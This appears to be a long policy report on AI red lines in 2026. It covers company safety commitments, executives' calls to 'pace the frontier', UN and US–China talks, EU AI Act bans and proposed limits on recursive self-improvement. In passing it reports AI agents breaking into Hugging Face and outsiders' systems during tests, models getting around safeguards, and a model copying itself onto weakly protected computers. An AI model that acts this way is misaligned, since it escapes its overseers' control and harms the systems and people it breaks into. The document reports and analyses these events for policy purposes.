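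### The companies' own red lines

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the nearest thing to a red line that AI developers have accepted. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promises.

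Several companies already had safety frameworks of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the summit, and Meta published one later.

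Since then, the companies have attached conditions to these promises. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, though it would still consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

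Kaplan's reasoning is understandable, but a promise that depends on what rivals do is weaker than a red line because it can lapse just when competition is fiercest. If two companies each promise to hold back only while the other does, neither is bound once one of them breaks its promise.

OpenAI's promise may have come close to being tested in the summer of 2026. The 2025 version of its framework required the company to halt further development of a model with critical abilities until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough. In August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the critical level in hacking. The company decided for itself how to respond, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the framework had required the steps OpenAI took.

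### What employees asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who wanted governments to help solve the problem Kaplan had described. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

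They asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. A government could meet much of this request by funding research into how inspectors might tell what a rival's chips are being used for. The text contains no ban, deadline or capability threshold.

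This probably helps to explain why the signatories are so senior. They include Kaplan, Zaremba, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two chief executives also signed, Amodei and Safe Superintelligence's Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever's company exists to build what the 2025 statement would prohibit, so someone can support the request and still want to build superintelligence.

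Several signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Sutskever thought that the effort had to be international and that doing it badly could make matters worse.

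### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI down. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly to keep up with the technology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents, with no worse intentions, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not estimate how likely this was. He also did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone. Anthropic had reported four cases that summer in which its own models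 reached outsiders' systems during tests.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the industry.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
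- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check the other's compliance.

None of this is a ban. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress would still seem fast. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compared it to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if they used the time well.

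This is a good reason for a delay, but it also supports a longer halt than Amodei wants. If researchers could learn so much from current models, they could keep learning from them during a complete stop.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it ever lost that belief in safety. This almost reverses the burden of proof in the superintelligence statement, under which building has to wait until scientists are convinced it is safe.

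In the November essay, Amodei also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He warned that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

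### How the other chief executives replied

Altman replied on X within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Musk wrote only "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. By the end of the day the four biggest laboratories, including Google, had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. This position is stronger than Amodei's in that it accepts a full stop, but it commits Google to nothing in practice, because a refusal by any company or country would free it not to pause.

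Altman and Musk also replied in very general terms, without specifying how much development should slow, for how long or who should enforce the slowdown. Within four days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the United Nations Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

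Amodei asked for something very like a red line when he proposed that countries start with narrow agreements all of them could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check what frontier models can do, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is a realistic place to begin because it would require little change from Anthropic. No legitimate customer wants to make such weapons, and the company already tries to block requests for help with them.

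Altman's most demanding proposal was closer to the superintelligence statement. He told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This resembles the statement's first condition, but does not require scientists in general to accept the evidence and leaves out public support. A company that judged its own evidence could decide for itself when it had met Altman's standard. His chief scientist's warning about the state of monitoring and alignment suggests that an independent judge would be harder to satisfy.

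Altman accepted that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) described the executives as pleading with the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building.

Delangue disagreed with much of this, even though his company, Hugging Face, had been the victim of the July attack. Xinhua reported that he warned against fear-based accounts of AI and said the biggest risk was an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and wider use of open-source AI. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest too, but the company's defenders had needed an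 open model when closed ones refused to help.

### Employees who back the American bill

Some staff at AI companies want much more than their chief executives do. Several current employees endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Scholz said these views were not his employer's.

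On a broad reading, the bill would make both companies' best models illegal, so these employees were supporting a law that might eliminate their own jobs. That is good evidence that they mean it, though we can't infer much from it about how many of their colleagues agree.

The table shows who has backed each proposal.

| Proposal | Leading companies | Chief executives | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
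| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, among 16 at the launch | Did not sign separately | Did not sign separately |
| Global Call, 2025 | None | None from the leading companies | Zaremba, Clinton, Goodfellow and others |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None | None from the leading companies at the launch | Some researchers |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None; individuals signed | Amodei and Sutskever | 1,386 signatories in all |
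| A slower pace, September 2026 | Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators; OpenAI later accepted some | Amodei, Altman and Musk, with support from Google's leaders | Some had asked in July for the means to do it |
| International ban on AI-made biological weapons, September 2026 | None as a formal signatory | Amodei | The Global Call's signatories support red lines in general |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | None | None | Several, including Cerón Uribe and Scholz |

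### Concern, rivals and commercial advantage

Many of the company leaders who ask governments to slow them down are probably sincere. Amodei has worked on AI risks since 2016, and well over a thousand employees who see unreleased models every day signed the July statement. Many of them hold shares or options that would lose value if progress slowed. But the statement asks for better tools, and its signers give up nothing until someone uses those tools.

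The companies' actions are a better test of their support, and so far they have given up a little. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more staff to security and monitoring. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public share sale.

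A wish for rules that bind rivals explains more of the record, including the conditions that the companies added to their safety frameworks, the complaint about competitive pressure in the July statement, and Amodei's request that governments make other companies match Anthropic. This motive is compatible with sincere concern, since a chief executive who feared both an AI catastrophe and a faster competitor would also ask for such rules.

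Critics suspect that the companies are seeking a commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for slowing it down. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares, citing a market that it estimated at $30 trillion. A leading company may favor rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

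Self-interest does not explain the pattern of support very well, though. It would lead Anthropic to want a slowdown that preserved its lead, and its rivals to want one that let them catch up. Because self-interest can explain support from both the leader and the followers, their support is weak evidence about whether it was the real motive.

The laws that a company lobbies for should be more revealing. After Anthropic's draft text for a federal AI law leaked, critics accused the company of retreating from strict regulation. In December Amodei admitted that the part overriding state laws was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied any retreat and promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum states could exceed. He also said that the rules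 should allow a dangerous model's release to be delayed or blocked. Readers can check his promise to support such rules against the bills that Anthropic backs in the coming months.

### Why a slowdown may still not happen

Companies that sincerely want a slowdown may still keep racing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official who worked on the security risks of foreign investment, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would do best by racing while the other waited, and worst by waiting while the other raced. Unless something binds them both, they both race, even though they would rather slow down together.

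Embedded evaluators could help by showing each company whether the other was keeping its word. But a company that caught its rival cheating would still need someone to make the rival stop, which is why the July signatories turned to the US government.

Martin's figures suggest that the government has reasons to hesitate too. Spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would affect far more than a few companies. AI shares fell in the days after the chief executives' announcements. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list on the stock market at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and investors who pay those prices expect rapid growth.

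Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and people can at most slow progress enough to put safeguards in place. The belief is more plausible for a technology that many groups could build cheaply than for frontier models, which currently need enormous numbers of chips. Societies have also held back other technologies that scientists could probably develop, such as human cloning.

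Anthropic's own speed limit shows how strong the pressure is. On 30 November the company announced it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a frontier model every four months and would otherwise put each one to work on the next immediately, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most about 12%, and a 90-day wait by up to 75%. Amodei said Anthropic might increase the wait over time.

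Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had dipped below their original price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, they rose about 8% in early trading, to just under $99. Many things affect one morning's trading, but investors evidently did not panic over a two-week wait and a six-week delay. They might react differently to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety researchers could use.

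## What have governments accepted and refused?

The company leaders and employees who wanted to slow AI development turned to governments because no company could make its rivals slow down too. By early December 2026, governments had banned some harmful uses of AI. The American and Chinese leaders had also endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but no government had endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

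### The European Union's bans

The firmest limits are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied in all 27 member states since 2 February 2025. It bans eight practices:

- manipulating people by hidden or deceptive means in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty with similar results
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
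- predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality
- building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer people's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
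- live face recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent.

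These are all red lines on use, and some are narrow. For example, Article 5 bars an employer from using AI to read its cashiers' moods, but not its customers'.

Article 5 applies to selling a system, putting it into service and using it. The Act exempts most research and development before a product reaches the market, along with military and national security uses. A company could therefore train a superintelligence in Paris without breaking any of the eight bans, as long as it kept the system in the laboratory.

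A different part of the Act deals with frontier AI and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations could cause large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply, and it can order them to withdraw a model. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead make developers stop at the same threshold.

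The bans in Article 5 were probably easier to agree on because they cost European industry little. Few companies there made much money from social scoring. A fixed limit on hacking ability or automated research, by contrast, would affect the most valuable products of some of the world's most valuable companies.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have come closest to agreeing on a red line for AI in the case of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and Biden left office two months later. Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement, so it appears to stand, but it does not legally bind Trump or Xi.

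Trump may since have gone further. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear launch is a major military action, so this agreement would include the 2024 principle and extend it to conventional war.

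However, the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi may have agreed to more than the Chinese government published, or Bessent may have described a general remark as a deal.

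Bessent's wording is also loose. An officer who presses a button because a machine advised it is "involved" in a strike but hardly controls it. Bessent first applied the principle to "any" military decision and then only to "major" ones. A drone that picks out and shoots one soldier on its own might break the first version but not the second.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen that day, which would have been a natural place to extend the nuclear principle to Russia. They affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's summary of the rest, in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), lists UN reform, more refined fuel and a warning to international courts,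 but not AI.

### The Trump–Xi dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have also agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong. They agreed on the talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

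Bessent proposed the warning system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This probably made agreement easier, but most plans for checking a ban on superintelligence would require inspectors to count chips. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks at that round of trade negotiations as the first dialogue on the subject (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

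Trump and Xi approved both ideas at their Washington summit later that week. The two governments then published nearly identical accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The table adds what each government later reported from Shenzhen.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
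| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military use, November | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |

The White House had announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept the term "AI" in its English statement. The difference has no practical effect.

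The more important problem is that nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

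Suppose the OpenAI agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July. The Chinese government might have mistaken this for an attack by American intelligence, and a quick call from the US government could have prevented a crisis. But OpenAI needed days to discover that its own agents were responsible, so for much of that time the US government would have had nothing to report. The two governments also did not commit, in what they published, to stopping the test that led to the break-in.

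It is uncertain whether the dialogue met on time. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, which met the deadline if their conversation counts as the "next exchange". Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December.

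The talks could still be useful. CBS News reported that the September summit also sped up work on military crisis communications, and quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. But Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the two countries can do much more. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable in their global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

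### The White House accord

Trump has preferred to rely on voluntary commitments from American companies. On 29 September 2026 he and the companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

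Under these deadlines, an auditor who starts work in December may have no agreed standards to check against until the end of January. The six do not include Amazon or Microsoft, although both develop large models.

These steps do not prohibit any kind of AI. A company with a safety team and an auditor could meet both deadlines and start building a superintelligence in February. An auditor might still discourage recklessness, especially at companies that are public or plan to go public. The accord also shows that the administration does not object to outside scrutiny of AI companies, at least when it is voluntary and American.

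### The leaders' call

Norway and Finland led the broadest statement by governments so far, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It went online on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real systems, and that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

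Reports disagree about how many countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission, whereas Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counts 22 countries. The Finnish president's website lists 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the Commission, and two are Finnish, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. That leaves 20 countries:

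- in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The higher counts most likely come from counting every name, or every name except von der Leyen's, as a separate country. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The call is still open to other leaders, so the number may grow.

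Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China have the leading developers, and Britain is home to Google DeepMind. France's absence is surprising, because President Emmanuel Macron called for stronger controls at the UN the same week. The signatories still have some leverage. The Netherlands can refuse export licences for ASML's machines, and losing access to Germany, Canada and Australia would hurt a company's business.

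The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

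Governments can make testing mandatory, which companies cannot do for one another. The leaders therefore asked companies for something their own governments could have promised to put into law. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, which already requires developers of the largest models to test them.

A country can "explore" an idea for a decade without acting on it. Even if the institution were created, it would only hold a meeting when a threshold was reached. Suppose the threshold were the ability to break into weakly protected computers and install a working AI model there, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in most of its attempts. A developer would breach the Beijing red lines once its model could copy itself in this way without human approval and help. Under the leaders' proposal, diplomats would meet to discuss the model while customers continued to use it.

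The call does not forbid anything, and it does not mention superintelligence, red lines or a pause. Its firmest statement is that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Taken literally, this would rule out any superintelligence that people could not control. But the leaders did not explain how to judge whether a system is under control, or what should happen if it is not.

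Its weakness is also why such different governments could sign it. Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the Emirates can agree that somebody should test the most powerful models, but they are unlikely to agree on what the police may do with face recognition. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted every country to license advanced systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities and shut out companies that broke basic safety rules.

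### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump has rejected international control of AI several times. He told the UN in September that he opposed it and said so again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His main reason is the race with China. ABC News quotes him telling reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins".

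His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reconciled this with the Chinese talks by writing that the United States is willing to discuss AI, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports this and adds that Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. This position would allow a direct line to Beijing but not the inspectors that most plans for a ban depend on.

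American policy has changed considerably in three years. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the third summit, in Paris, although China signed it.

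China sounds more open to international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September 2026 it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi has repeatedly said that AI must always remain under human control, a statement almost identical to one in the leaders' call.

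But China did not sign the call, and Xi's phrase commits his government to very little. He has not named any ability that AI systems must not have, or offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres. In Washington he spoke of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good", which puts development first. China may be more willing than the United States to accept a global limit, or it may find it easy to praise one while the Americans are sure to block it. China's response to an American offer to accept a limit would show which is true, but Trump has not made such an offer.

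### The United Nations

The UN's own process cannot forbid anything either. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on evidence without recommending policies, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Two of the Global Call's ten examples, on nuclear launches and autonomous weapons, are therefore outside their remit.

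At the dialogue's launch in September 2025, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said it aimed to give every country a voice. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) named three challenges, none of which was loss of human control: the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, rules that were too slow, and the energy that AI uses.

A year later the UN was much more worried. On 21 September 2026 its scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and cited the attack on Hugging Face. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, Aguirre reports. In February the General Assembly had approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

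The Security Council can in principle bind every member state. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it could not impose a limit on AI that Trump opposed.

UN talks can go slowly even on a single red line, as they have on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026. In late September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still asking for negotiations to begin.

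### Will governments meet the Global Call's deadline?

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on a list of red lines or set up an inspectorate, and they will almost certainly not do both before the year ends.

They are also likely to miss the organisers' easier targets, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement opening treaty talks. The leaders' call comes fairly close to the ministerial statement, since it has a group of willing countries and suggests an institution, but it doesn't name a red line or propose a treaty.

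The last large meeting due before the deadline is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump will host and see Xi again. They might confirm in writing what Bessent reported about military decisions, which would be a partial success for the Global Call's supporters. A general agreement on red lines there is very unlikely, given what Washington has asked of the G20. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to develop a "new global code" for AI, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

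The Global Call's 15-month deadline was ambitious but not absurd. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to sign a treaty against landmines by the end of 1997, and 122 countries did so 14 months later. Canada succeeded partly by not waiting for the United States, Russia and China, none of which signed. Norway, which hosted the final landmine talks, and Canada have both signed the leaders' call and could try the same method for AI. It would work less well, because most members of the landmine treaty had mines to give up, whereas the countries behind the leaders' call have few frontier models.

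### Which limits governments accept

The table takes the Global Call's ten examples and gives the strongest commitment that governments have made on each.

| Example | Strongest commitment so far | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI | Biden and Xi affirmed human control in 2024 | Political statement |
| Weapons that kill without human control | Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement, on Bessent's account | Spoken agreement |
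| Mass surveillance and social scoring | The EU bans social scoring and restricts live face recognition by police | Law |
| Passing AI off as a human | The EU requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI | Law |
| Sexual abuse images and manipulative contact with minors | The EU has agreed to ban AI that makes the images | Law |
| Manipulating large populations | The EU bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Law |
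| Copying or improving itself without permission | None | – |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Older treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, without mentioning AI | Treaty |
| Uncontrolled release of AI that can carry out major cyberattacks | None; the US–China channel covers incidents afterwards | – |
| Being impossible to shut down | The leaders' call endorses human control in general terms | Declaration |

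Governments have made some commitment on all six example red lines about how AI is used, and four of those commitments are in European law. They have made no binding commitment specific to AI on the four about how AI systems behave. European law does require developers of the largest models to reduce the risks from such behaviour, but it sets no fixed level of ability at which they must stop.

There are several likely reasons for this. Police forces and employers already answer to regulators, and people who suffer from social scoring can complain. A limit on an AI system's abilities needs tests that scientists are still developing. It would also restrict the companies that the US and Chinese governments expect to win the race for them. Governments have done least about what AI systems might do by themselves, which is what the Beijing scientists and many of the Global Call's signatories fear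 most.

A ban on superintelligence has even less official support. Individual legislators back the American and British bills, but the British government has declined to support Sobel's bill, and the Trump administration wants American companies to lead. Breese found in October 2026 that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence, although politicians had made proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

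Kanishka Narayan, the British minister responsible for AI, told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

The claim does not hold up. A company can overcome a shortage of data centres by building more. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies other people's work usually risks a lawsuit from the owners, not a criminal charge. The law also does little to restrict training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken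 place in Britain. Narayan gave the supposed ban as a reason not to introduce a bill.

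## Why do supporters of both approaches now seek limits on self-improving AI?

In the autumn of 2026, campaigners for a ban and campaigners for red lines both made limits on self-improving AI a priority, though no government has made a commitment on the issue. The scientists in Beijing had already put AI that copies or improves itself first on their list of red lines. Supporters of a ban also see limiting recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a way to prevent superintelligence, because they expect companies to build it by handing the research over to AI systems. A limit would apply while those systems were still weak enough for people to switch off.

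Other routes to superintelligence would remain open, but they would presumably take longer and give safety researchers more time to prepare.

### Four requests for a limit

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines on AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A week later he wrote to countries and AI developers, according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Campaigners describe his request on recursive self-improvement slightly differently. AI Safety Connect says he asked companies to limit it, whereas Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, says he urged countries to pressure the companies. Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wanted governments to require incident reports and verify what AI systems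 can do, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

On 24 September CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the organisers of the Global Call, joined AI Safety Connect in asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The three organisations want governments to turn the limits that companies now set and judge for themselves into a common threshold that an independent party verifies. An authority with legal powers would also oversee models that companies use only internally, which is essential because self-improvement happens before release. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings independently.

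Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, made similar demands four days later. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability. The institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, also signed the 24 September statement, as did two organisers of the Global Call.

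Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November, referring to recursive self-improvement. He then proposed a "skinny bill" that would restrict RSI until people had better control of the situation. Reason reports that when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders.

| Request | Addressed to | The limit would last until | Who would check |
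|---|---|---|---|
| Türk, 14 September | Countries and AI companies | Research has made RSI safe, on Brakel's account | Governments |
| CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 24 September | Governments | RSI can be done safely | An independent authority and auditors |
| Future of Life Institute, 28 September | Countries, which would press companies | Research has made RSI safe | Independent, binding oversight |
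| Casar, November | The US Congress | People have better control | Not yet specified |

All four limits are conditional, like the prohibition in the superintelligence statement, but none requires public support before companies can resume. Because Casar's new proposal is conditional, it is milder than the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. None of the four specifies how much AI involvement in research would be too much.

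### How the loop works

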